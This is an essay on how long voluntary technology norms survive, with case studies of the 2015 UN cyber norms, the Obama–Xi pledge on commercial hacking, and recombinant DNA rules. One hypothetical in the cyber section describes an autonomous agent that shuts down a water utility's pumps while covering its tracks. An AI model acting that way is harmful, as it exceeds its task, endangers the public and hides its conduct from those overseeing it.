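# How Long Voluntary Technology Norms Last as Capabilities Advance

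## What non-binding norms are and how their decay can be measured

A non-binding norm is a publicly stated rule of conduct that carries no legal penalty of its own. For example, biologists have agreed to hold off on certain experiments, space agencies have adopted guidelines against leaving debris in orbit, and governments have promised not to carry out some cyber operations. AI companies have more recently made similar promises. Several publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous AI capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires.

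People write voluntary norms for the technology they know, which then improves. A numerical limit may come to cover harmless products or miss dangerous ones. An act that no one could perform when the norm was adopted may become easy. It is hard to establish how long a norm lasts as technology improves, partly because scholars disagree about what it means for a norm to decline.

International lawyers use narrower definitions. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement as one between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern. The legal rules on compliance and responsibility for breach therefore do not apply to it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, is drafting its own definition. *Non-Legally Binding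 International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reported that the drafting committee's current text defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The words "as such" mean that the agreement may still have legal relevance, for instance in interpreting a treaty. The phrase "under international law" leaves open whether the agreement binds a participant under its own domestic law. The committee deliberately left out private entities. Both definitions therefore exclude a company's safety policy or a moratorium among scientists, although these rely on much the same forces of reputation, reciprocity and self-interest.

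### Why governments and companies choose a promise over a law

One attraction of non-binding agreements is speed. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that State Department review of a non-binding agreement amounts to an exchange of emails, sometimes with advice to change "shall" to "intend to". A binding agreement needs permission to negotiate, legal review and a report to Congress, and a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The emissions clause of the 2015 Paris climate agreement uses "should" instead of the binding "shall". This let the Obama administration join without asking Congress, which would probably have refused.

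Flexibility and easy exit matter at least as much. A party that leaves a non-binding agreement breaks no law, and officials often expect less damage to its reputation than if it had left a binding one. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency explained that the agency prefers non-binding agreements because its funding might be cut before it could deliver. Bradley and colleagues add that non-binding agreements suit subjects that are still changing, where governments want some experience before they commit themselves, and new technologies are nearly always still changing. Companies have the same motives and face fewer hurdles, since a company can write its policy alone, publish it the same week and replace it later.

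Non-binding agreements are less credible than binding ones. When President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to secure the American commitment. Still, the difference can be smaller than it looks, since compliance with treaties also depends largely on self-interest and reputation. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, a researcher described a statistical synthesis of studies covering 53 treaties, which concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. So if a voluntary norm is short-lived, that does not by itself prove that a treaty would have done better.

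### Shelf life and its four end points

The shelf life of a norm is the time from its adoption to one of four end points:

- First serious breach: the first well-documented act, by a party the norm addresses, that contradicts its central requirement. Norway formally objected to the international moratorium on commercial whaling, halted its hunt in 1986 anyway, and resumed in 1993, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, recount.
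- Obsolescence: the norm is still in force, but its wording or numbers no longer pick out the dangerous activity. A guideline might define a sensitive computer by a fixed speed that ordinary office machines later exceed.
- Formal weakening: an official change removes or loosens a requirement. A company might publish a new edition of its safety policy without the old promise to halt development.
- Replacement by a binding rule: two competition authorities that have cooperated under a memorandum of understanding might sign a binding agreement in its place.

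A revision that tightens a norm does not count as an end point, so the norm's shelf life continues. If a norm reaches several end points, its shelf life ends at the first, but the later ones should still be recorded.

The length of time an agreement stays in force is easier to measure than compliance with it. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of how long American international agreements stay in force, Nyarko (2019) rejected compliance as a measure because it is hard to define, hard to verify and nearly impossible to compare across subjects, such as between a breached tax treaty and a breached arms treaty.

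But it is a crude measure, and Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, objected to reading it as strength. An agreement may end because a party walked out, because its term ran out, or because the parties replaced it with something better, and only a walkout is much evidence of whether that party keeps its word. Swaine also pointed to "zombie pacts", which remain on the official list long after they have ceased to matter. Both objections are good reasons to record how a norm ended as well as when. Replacement by a binding rule, for example, may be what a norm's drafters hoped for. Obsolescence is included as a category to cover zombie pacts, though its date is the hardest of the four to establish because no official announces it.

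### Minimum ages and untested norms

Many norms have not reached any end point. If a norm adopted in year *a* is still in force in year *c*, its shelf life *T* is known only to exceed *c* − *a*. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Suppose one norm ended after four years and another, adopted ten years ago, is still in force. Their average shelf life is more than seven years. Treating the surviving norm as if it ended today would give an average of seven, and leaving it out would give four, which is a larger underestimate.

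Nyarko handled this problem with survival analysis, a family of methods from medical research, applied to 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agreement still in force ends in the next period. In the widely used Cox model it takes the form

*h*(*t* | *x*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(*x*′*β*)

where *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that depends only on age, *x* lists an agreement's characteristics, and *β* measures how far each characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. Surviving agreements contribute the years they have lasted without anyone having to guess when they will end. Nyarko found that treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate outlast comparable agreements passed by simple majorities in both houses.

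The decay of voluntary technology norms cannot be measured this exactly. Nyarko could work from an annual State Department list of binding agreements, but non-binding agreements had no central register. Bradley and colleagues had to assemble more than three thousand of them, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over twenty agencies. Some texts remain unavailable. For example, the text of the cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping concluded in 2015 was still undisclosed in 2023, and the public had only each government's announcement of it. With a dozen or so well-documented cases, each different in kind, a regression would give false precision, so careful comparison of cases is the realistic method.

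A norm's age can also mislead, since a norm may last because no one has been able to break it or because no one has wanted to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high rates of compliance with treaties often reflect how little the treaties require. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala likewise notes that some agreements only ratify the status quo. Perfect compliance with such an agreement is not evidence that it restrained anyone.

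A norm, however old, has been tested only when some party it addresses had the means to break it and something to gain from doing so, and outsiders had a fair chance of noticing. A norm is durable if it held under those conditions. Suppose a company promises strict safeguards for any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack. Until the company has such a model, it gives up almost nothing by keeping the promise. For norms like this, the time since a breach first became possible is more informative than the time since adoption, and the two can differ by many years.

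### Decay from capability and decay from politics

Advancing capability can undermine a norm by changing what its wording covers, so that the rule no longer fits the danger. It can also increase the temptation to break a rule that still fits, as when an impossible experiment becomes feasible or its payoff rises from a publication to a large commercial market. In both cases the technology causes the decay, and a drafter could in principle have planned for it.

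Norms also end for reasons that have little to do with technology. A new government repudiates its predecessor's promises, two states quarrel over an unrelated issue, or a company sees a rival gaining customers and drops a costly precaution. Capability played only a small part in the case of whaling, for example. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that support for whaling grew in Norway, Iceland and Japan during the 1990s, even though people in those countries were eating less whale meat and the industry had little economic importance. They attribute much of the change to a backlash against American threats of sanctions and activists' assaults on whaling ships, which made whaling a matter of principle.

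Separating the two causes means asking whether the norm would have ended when it did if the technology had stood still. Often both causes were at work, because a new capability increases the benefit of breaking the norm and competition pushes some party to seek that benefit. In those cases, it helps to check whether the norm gave way soon after a technical advance or soon after an election or a rival's product launch. If parties without the new capability abandoned the norm too, that would point to politics. The reasons a party gives for leaving deserve less weight, since it has an interest in how its departure looks.

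### What research on norm decline has found

Political scientists studied how international norms emerge long before they studied how those norms decline. The standard model of the 1990s described how advocates first promote a norm, how it spreads among states, and how people come to take it for granted, but it did not cover decline. Later researchers examined what happens when powerful actors turn against an established norm.

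Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six illustrative case studies to examine why some challenged norms disappear while others only shrink. They argue that when challengers are stronger than a norm's defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its broader context is. Challengers abolish a precise norm when the context changes, because no one can reinterpret it to fit. If the norm is vague and the context is stable, they settle for a narrower reading.

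Panke and Petersohn's claim poses a problem for technology norms that set numerical limits. Drafters like these limits because they are easy to check, but supporters cannot reinterpret a fixed number to fit new circumstances. Applying the claim to technology needs some care, because Panke and Petersohn have mainly the normative environment in mind, meaning the other rules and expectations around a norm, rather than the state of engineering. Still, the same mechanism seems to apply. Once machines exceed a fixed limit, its supporters must amend it or lose it.

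Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a norm's application (whether it covers a situation and what it requires there) from disputes over its validity (whether anyone ought to be bound by it at all). Disputes over application are normal and can strengthen a norm by making it clearer. Their example is the "responsibility to protect", the principle, adopted at a UN summit in 2005, that states must protect their populations from mass atrocities and that other states must step in if they fail. When France's foreign minister invoked it after a cyclone struck Myanmar and the junta refused foreign help, other governments rejected the idea, which made it clear that the principle did not generally cover natural disasters. Disputes over the whaling moratorium moved from application to validity, as governments argued first about exemptions for scientific and aboriginal hunting and later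 about whether the ban should exist. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard a norm as eroding when violations become widespread and the parties no longer describe them as violations.

They also expect precise norms to provoke fewer disputes over application. If they and Panke and Petersohn are both right, a precise technology norm should end suddenly, with few disputes beforehand to serve as a warning.

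This literature often distinguishes breaking a norm from disowning it. In Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter discussed Ryder McKeown's work on American interrogation policy after 2001. She doubted that McKeown had proved open repudiation more damaging than ordinary violation, but agreed that claiming a norm no longer applies is different from violating it and denying the violation. Measuring first serious breach and formal weakening separately preserves this distinction. Repudiation may also have mixed effects. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that publicly rejecting a norm still confirms that it exists and can help settle its meaning.

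*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) poses the strongest challenge to measuring norm decay. It re-examines four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring a formal declaration of war. None had vanished, though they had become obsolete or been replaced or modified. Percy and Sandholtz argue that compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength because it rises and falls, and norms can survive many violations. Norms are resilient because each belongs to a larger structure of related norms, and some that seem to be fading reappear decades later in altered form.

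Much of this is compatible with measuring shelf life. Obsolescence and replacement are already end points, and formal weakening is one kind of modification. Each marks the date on which a particular written rule stopped serving its original purpose, whether or not the norm still exists. For example, when a limit on the speed of exported computers goes out of date, the wider expectation that states should not arm their adversaries may be as strong as ever.

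The date of first serious breach, by contrast, does measure compliance. A single violation can set that date even if every other party condemns it and the violator later returns to the rule, so shelf life will understate the resilience of norms that recover. The best remedy is to record, alongside the date, whether the violator denied the act, excused it or claimed a right to it, and whether others followed. Even then, most AI norms are less than ten years old, too young to show the kind of revival that Percy and Sandholtz find over long stretches of history. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) reports that scholars still reach competing conclusions depending on whether they look at a norm's legal character, at compliance, or at concordance, which is roughly how far the parties endorse the norm in what they say. Shelf life does not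 settle that dispute, but two people with the same documents should usually arrive at the same date.

### Three design features

Some norms contain provisions that might slow their decay. One is a review clause, which requires the parties to re-examine the norm at set times or after set events. An amendment procedure permits change but does not require anyone to consider it. In a fast-moving field, a review clause is meant to ensure that someone checks the norm's numbers before they become outdated. A scheduled review also risks giving opponents a regular opportunity to loosen the rule.

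A capability-indexed trigger imposes a duty once a technology reaches a stated level of performance. For example, a frontier safety framework might require stronger security for any model that can give serious help with a biological weapon. Drafters can use such triggers to write rules for systems that do not exist yet. However, the trigger level can still become outdated, and the duty depends on somebody measuring the capability correctly and admitting the result.

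A standing body is a permanent committee or organisation that interprets, monitors or updates a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think a body that interprets the norm is important in the long run because it can keep arguments about application from turning into arguments about validity. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) studied 150 international organisations and found that those with large staffs were less likely to die, while flexibility clauses in the founding treaties made no measurable difference. This supports the case for standing bodies only indirectly, because organisations can outlive the usefulness of their rules. The International Whaling Commission has lasted since the 1940s, yet neither camp could win the three-quarters majority needed to change its rules, and no body had the authority to settle what the existing rules meant.

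## Cyber operations: the UN norms of 2015 and the US–China pledge on commercial theft

In June 2015, experts from 20 countries meeting at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary rules for what states should and should not do to computer networks. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither of their governments would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The UN rules failed their first hard test within six months, though governments have endorsed them repeatedly since. China may have kept its pledge on trade secrets for a time, but by the end of 2018 the United States was openly accusing China of violating it.

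### What the eleven norms require

The norms appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015), the report of a small panel that works by consensus. The panel's members that year included Russia, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The UN uses the term "ICTs" (information and communications technologies) for what most people would call computers and networks.

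Three of the norms concern critical infrastructure, such as the power and water systems a population depends on. Under norm (f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages such infrastructure or disrupts its service to the public, if the operation violates the state's obligations under international law. Under norm (g), states should protect their own infrastructure. Under norm (h), they should help when another state's infrastructure is attacked, and act on appropriate requests to curb attacks coming from their own territory.

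Norm (k) covers computer emergency response teams, the specialists who contain an intrusion and repair the damage. States should not harm the systems of another country's team or use their own team for attacks. The remaining norms cover topics such as human rights online, the reporting of software flaws and the spread of malicious tools, which some governments also restrict through export controls on intrusion software. The United States had particularly wanted the norms on infrastructure and response teams, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*.

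The report's summary leaves out the legal condition in norm (f). Because of this condition, a state at war could argue that a power station supplying an enemy army is a lawful military target. Another paragraph of the report confirms that the norms do not prohibit anything that international law allows. Norm (k) has no such condition, so on paper it is stricter.

### The power grid attack and NotPetya

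On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The intruders also erased data on the companies' computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms on the same day. The United Nations' *OEWG Zero Draft* (2021) recounts that in resolution 70/237 all member states agreed by consensus to let the 2015 report guide their use of ICTs. Norm (f) lasted 180 days before its first serious breach if counted from 26 June, when the experts finished their work, but less than a day if counted from the General Assembly's endorsement.

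Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but a detailed public case came only in October 2020, when the US Justice Department announced charges against six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The charges covered this attack, a second attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2016, and the NotPetya malware of June 2017. Russia denied the charges.

NotPetya was much more destructive. Its operators hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax accounting program on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread from Ukrainian banks, ministries and utilities to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, and the White House put the damage in the billions of dollars. The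 Kremlin's spokesman called the accusation groundless.

Both attacks count as serious breaches if the attribution to Russia is right, and the evidence for it is strong. Norm (f) leaves room to argue that the targets were military, but Russia never made that argument because it denied both the attacks and, at the time, any part in the war in eastern Ukraine. It therefore never disputed the norm itself. Russia's own expert had joined the consensus in 2015, so it is hard to argue that the norm did not apply to Russia.

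### From failed talks to a permanent forum

The resolution of December 2015 also called for another expert group to continue studying threats, norms and international law, according to a United Nations report on those talks. That group ended without agreement on 23 June 2017, four days before NotPetya, because its members disagreed about law. The American expert, Michele Markoff, complained that some members would not confirm that the rights of self-defence and countermeasures, and the law of armed conflict, apply to cyber operations. Cuba's representative objected that confirming this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war. Nobody proposed withdrawing the eleven norms, and the 2015 report stood, so the failure of the talks does not count as a formal weakening of the norms.

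Governments then split the negotiations between two groups, which ran in parallel from 2018 to 2021, according to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States sponsored a sixth expert group with limited membership, and Russia sponsored an "open-ended working group" that any state could join. UNIDIR notes that running both at once strained the diplomatic staff of smaller states in particular. Both groups still adopted consensus reports in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms, and the expert group added guidance on how to interpret each norm.

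A second working group sat from 2021 to July 2025. During its term, a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat cut off users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe in the first hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia in May 2022. The working group still ended in consensus, though Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes deep divisions and last-minute edits in the negotiations. The group's final report created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16.

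The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full session on 20–24 July. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping states build their defences, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles that each end in a review conference. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the conference will examine how the Mechanism works, and that the Mechanism will continue whatever the conference decides. The conference will therefore review the institution more than the norms.

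The Mechanism's decisions so far have been procedural. In July delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, confirmed who would lead the thematic groups. Several delegations objected because they wanted member states to choose the leaders. EU Cyber Direct reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, many of them operators and researchers with direct knowledge of attacks. Any single government could block an organisation without giving a reason.

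The delegates also took up the old disagreement about what the norms should become. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Pacific Islands Forum wanted the existing eleven norms fully implemented before anything else, and the EU presented an overview of its laws and agencies under each norm. Armenia was open to adding voluntary norms over time. Russia's delegation called for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so each side can block the other, and binding rules look unlikely to replace the norms soon.

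AI came up throughout the debate on threats. According to UNIDIR's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for software flaws, speeds up attacks and lets less skilled groups attempt them. The African Union asked the group on threats to make AI a priority, while other speakers warned against duplicating UN talks on AI governance. López also co-chairs those talks, which could help connect the two processes. The July session adopted no norm on AI.

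### Wording that named no technology

None of the eleven norms mentions a type of malware, a method of intrusion or a level of computing power. Norm (f) prohibits an effect, damage to infrastructure or disruption of its service, however an attacker causes it. The 2015 grid attack depended on people operating stolen remote-access accounts by hand, but an AI system that broke into a utility on its own and switched off the power would cause the same prohibited effect. The norm still covers the dangerous activity after eleven years of rapid technical change, so it has not become obsolete.

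AI may make this norm harder to apply. The norm covers operations that a state conducts or "knowingly" supports and damage that it causes "intentionally". EU Cyber Direct warns that AI brings forms of autonomy that "strain norms written for human-directed conduct". Suppose an intelligence agency sends an autonomous agent to copy files from a water company, and the agent shuts down the pumps while covering its tracks. The agency could truthfully say it never intended the damage. NotPetya already raised a milder version of this problem, since the attackers aimed at Ukraine and may not have meant to disable a shipping company in Denmark.

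Because the wording is so general, outsiders struggle to tell whether a state has complied. The United Nations expert report of 2021 confirmed that each state decides what counts as critical infrastructure. Ghana lists 13 sectors. The United States added election systems only in January 2017, after Russian intrusions during the 2016 campaign, so it was unclear at the time whether the norm covered those intrusions. It is also unclear whether the norm covers preparation for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside American energy, water and transport networks to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. Even if the charge is true, norm (f) does not clearly forbid such access, because unused access does not damage or impair anything.

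Attribution adds to the difficulty. The 2015 experts noted that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. They also said that accusations "should be substantiated", but not to whom or by what standard. No UN body rules on such evidence, and the Global Mechanism cannot easily take on that role while its consensus rule gives accused states a veto.

The result was visible at the closing meeting in July 2026. Russia's delegate dismissed Italy's remarks about attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure as baseless and accused Ukraine of attacking civilian infrastructure in Russia, according to the UN transcript. Ukraine's delegate replied that the country was defending itself under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the chair thanked both delegates and moved on.

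Norm (f) has been violated, but it has not eroded in Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's sense, because governments still treat attacks on civilian infrastructure as violations. They accuse each other of such attacks and deny carrying them out. It is unclear whether the norm has prevented any attacks, since nobody has a count of those that states considered and abandoned. In the best-documented cases, a state attacked despite the norm.

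### The US–China pledge and FireEye's count

There are better data on the pledge that Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. Each promised that their government would not "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. A government could still steal the design of a fighter aircraft to learn how to shoot it down, but it was not supposed to give a domestic manufacturer a competitor's stolen turbine design. In November 2015, G20 leaders adopted much the same rule for all their members.

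Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best-known test of whether China was complying. The report reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests, going back to early 2013. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, of which 182 were at organisations in the United States and 80 were at organisations in 25 other countries. Active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

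Many people took this as good news about the pledge. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted the 90% fall over two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word. But the count includes intrusions into private and public organisations for any purpose, while the pledge covered only commercial theft. FireEye could also see only the networks of its own customers and of victims who had hired it. The figures for the latest months are the least reliable, because intruders often go unnoticed for a long time and a report published in June cannot include break-ins discovered later.

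Some intrusions continued after the pledge. FireEye found 13 groups that had compromised companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Its report lists ten episodes from around that period, including break-ins at semiconductor firms, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. In three of them the intruders had gathered files, apparently to remove them from the network, though in one case they had done so in 2014. FireEye did not record business files leaving the network after the pledge in any of the ten episodes. Several targets held technology with both military and civilian uses, such as navigation software, so the purpose of the intrusions was unclear. FireEye's director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, conceded in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state or whether their motives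 were economic.

### Did the decline begin before the pledge?

In FireEye's monthly series, intrusions began falling in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 pledge, so the pledge does not explain why the decline began. They dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Other events fit the timing better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with commercial hacking, the first American charges of this kind against foreign officials. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* links the drop in attacks to that case. The charges followed a series of public exposures in 2013, including a report that traced years of corporate theft to a single army unit. Xi was also centralising the military and cracking down on officers who used state resources for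 private gain, which would have discouraged hacking on the side. FireEye attributed the decline to American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms.

The pledge may still have mattered. In August and September 2015, reports emerged that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and Obama publicly warned of measures if the hacking continued. This pressure gave China a strong reason to sign and to limit the most visible theft afterwards. The pledge may therefore have recorded a concession that American pressure had already begun to extract, and given both sides a date from which to judge whether China kept to it. FireEye's data cannot be used to tell whether the pledge contributed to the decline or the decline would have continued anyway, because no comparable country faced the same pressure without signing.

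Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. Fortune raised this possibility at the time, and later cases lend it some support. The five officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, whereas the most important American case of 2018 concerned hackers who allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If the hacking passed from military units to more careful civilian ones, FireEye's count would have fallen faster than the theft did.

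### The accusations of 2018

The two governments reaffirmed the 2015 understandings in October 2017. But on 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. On 20 December the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said their group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used this access to reach those firms' data. American officials called the intrusions a violation of the pledge, and Britain said they broke China's commitments to the UK and the G20. China's foreign ministry denied the accusations and accused Washington of inventing facts.

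Joyce's accusation came three years and six weeks after the pledge, but the breach came earlier. Prosecutors traced the December case to a campaign that began around 2014, which suggests that at least one group continued without pause after the pledge. An earlier indictment, unsealed in November 2017, described the theft of confidential files on a satellite-navigation product from the American company Trimble in January 2016, less than four months after the pledge. The accused worked for Boyusec, a Chinese security firm that private researchers had tied to the Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not allege that the state was behind the theft.

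The pledge's end can only be placed between two known dates, which statisticians call interval censoring. The pledge lasted under four months if Boyusec was stealing for the ministry. Otherwise it could have lasted until about 2017, though certainly no later than 2018 if the American evidence is sound. The United States also had an interest in making the accusation, because the Trump administration was imposing tariffs on China in 2018 and cited cyber theft as one of the grounds. Britain's support makes it less likely that the charge was only a move in the trade dispute.

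### Compliance and endorsement

It is unclear which promise lasted longer before its first serious breach. The UN norm on infrastructure lasted 180 days, while the pledge lasted under four months if Boyusec was stealing for the ministry and perhaps two years if it was not. The UN norm has had far more government support. Governments reaffirmed it in 2021 and 2025 and built a permanent institution around it, while the pledge had only two parties and meant little once one accused the other of cheating.

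Technology had little to do with either outcome. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid because the two countries were in conflict, and it could have done so before the norm existed. The US–China pledge weakened as the 2015 threat of sanctions receded and relations worsened. A clearer rule on who judges the evidence might have helped both agreements, but neither needed better technical drafting.

Repeated endorsement is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that denies its attacks can still sign a text condemning them every few years. The endorsements are of some use to states that accuse such a government. On 13 July 2026 Romania, other EU states and their allies jointly condemned hostile cyber activities by groups that they said Russia controls. A week later Romania repeated the charge at the Mechanism in front of a delegation from Russia, which had accepted the same norms.

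The evidence that the US–China pledge changed a government's behavior, if only for a while, is stronger than the evidence that the UN norms did. The most likely reason is that China faced the threat of US sanctions when it made the pledge in September 2015. Russia faced no comparable penalty when it agreed to the UN norms in June 2015, and the first US charges over the attack on Ukraine's power grid came almost five years after the blackout.

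## Recombinant DNA: from the 1974 moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, such as a frog gene and a loop of bacterial DNA. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time the cell divides.

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced that request with graded safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made similar rules, the NIH Guidelines, a condition of its grants in June 1976. The Guidelines still apply fifty years later, though NIH has loosened them many times and has now drafted a replacement.

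### The letter and the seven-month pause

Researchers usually copied their new DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut and swap genes with other microbes. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The paper also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a rough end date from the start.

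The letter drew protests from many scientists, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Several groups were already planning such experiments and knew how to do them, so the pause did restrain people, though the wait was only seven months. Time's *Doomsday* found no comparable self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use.

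### Matching containment to estimated risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk.

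The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required only the ordinary precautions of a clinical laboratory. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually required low-risk containment, with safety cabinets for work that might release droplets. DNA from mammals and birds required moderate-risk containment because it might carry viruses able to infect people. The highest level required airlocks, showers on exit and filtered exhaust air. The participants deferred a few experiments, including copying toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

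A second kind of barrier was biological. Researchers could use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and could relax the physical precautions as these bacteria improved.

NIH's 1976 Guidelines turned this scheme into two scales and assigned each type of experiment a level on both. Physical containment ran from P1, standard good practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK1, researchers could use the common laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. At EK2, they had to use altered strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

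The Asilomar participants described their risk ratings as interim and expected to raise or lower them as evidence came in. They proposed annual workshops to reassess the hazards. Their plan therefore allowed for looser rules if the evidence supported them.

### Thirty months without a revision

The Asilomar agreement might not have lasted much longer if NIH had not replaced it. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by spring 1976 the agreement was losing its influence over scientists and local critics were threatening to have the research regulated or banned. NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, without waiting to finish an environmental impact statement.

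Within six months, the 1976 Guidelines clearly needed revision. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the Guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had created in response to the 1974 letter, began a revision in January 1977. Lawsuits, two rounds of public hearings and a long review by the health department followed, and the new version did not take effect until 2 January 1979.

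The new version included an amendment procedure. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. Changes then came quickly, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, recorded:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | NIH exempted many experiments it now judged harmless and lowered containment for others |
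| January 1980 | NIH lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH |
| November 1980 | NIH lowered containment for further host cells and simplified notification again |
| July 1981 | NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | NIH kept the rules mandatory for institutions it funded, with prior review for certain experiments |

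About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used E. coli K-12, so the 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the rules five years after they began.

The committee's case-by-case review lasted longest for experiments that put recombinant DNA into patients. NIH (1996) proposed to end the committee's power to approve these trials individually and to cut its membership from 25 to 15. The change took effect in 1997, leaving approval to the Food and Drug Administration, which already regulated the trials, but the committee kept discussing unusual trials in public. In 2018 NIH proposed to stop registering the trials. In 2019 it did so, ended the remaining reviews, and gave the committee a new name and a broader advisory role.

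The Guidelines' central requirement, that containment should match risk, stayed in place while estimates of the risk fell. If every loosening counts as formal weakening, the Guidelines lasted thirty months, until January 1979, but that figure is misleading because the central requirement continued.

### Why researchers complied

Money was the strongest reason researchers followed the NIH Guidelines. NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support, and other federal agencies soon required their own grantees to follow the same rules. The field was also small at first, and its members knew one another and were used to taking direction from NIH committees of fellow scientists.

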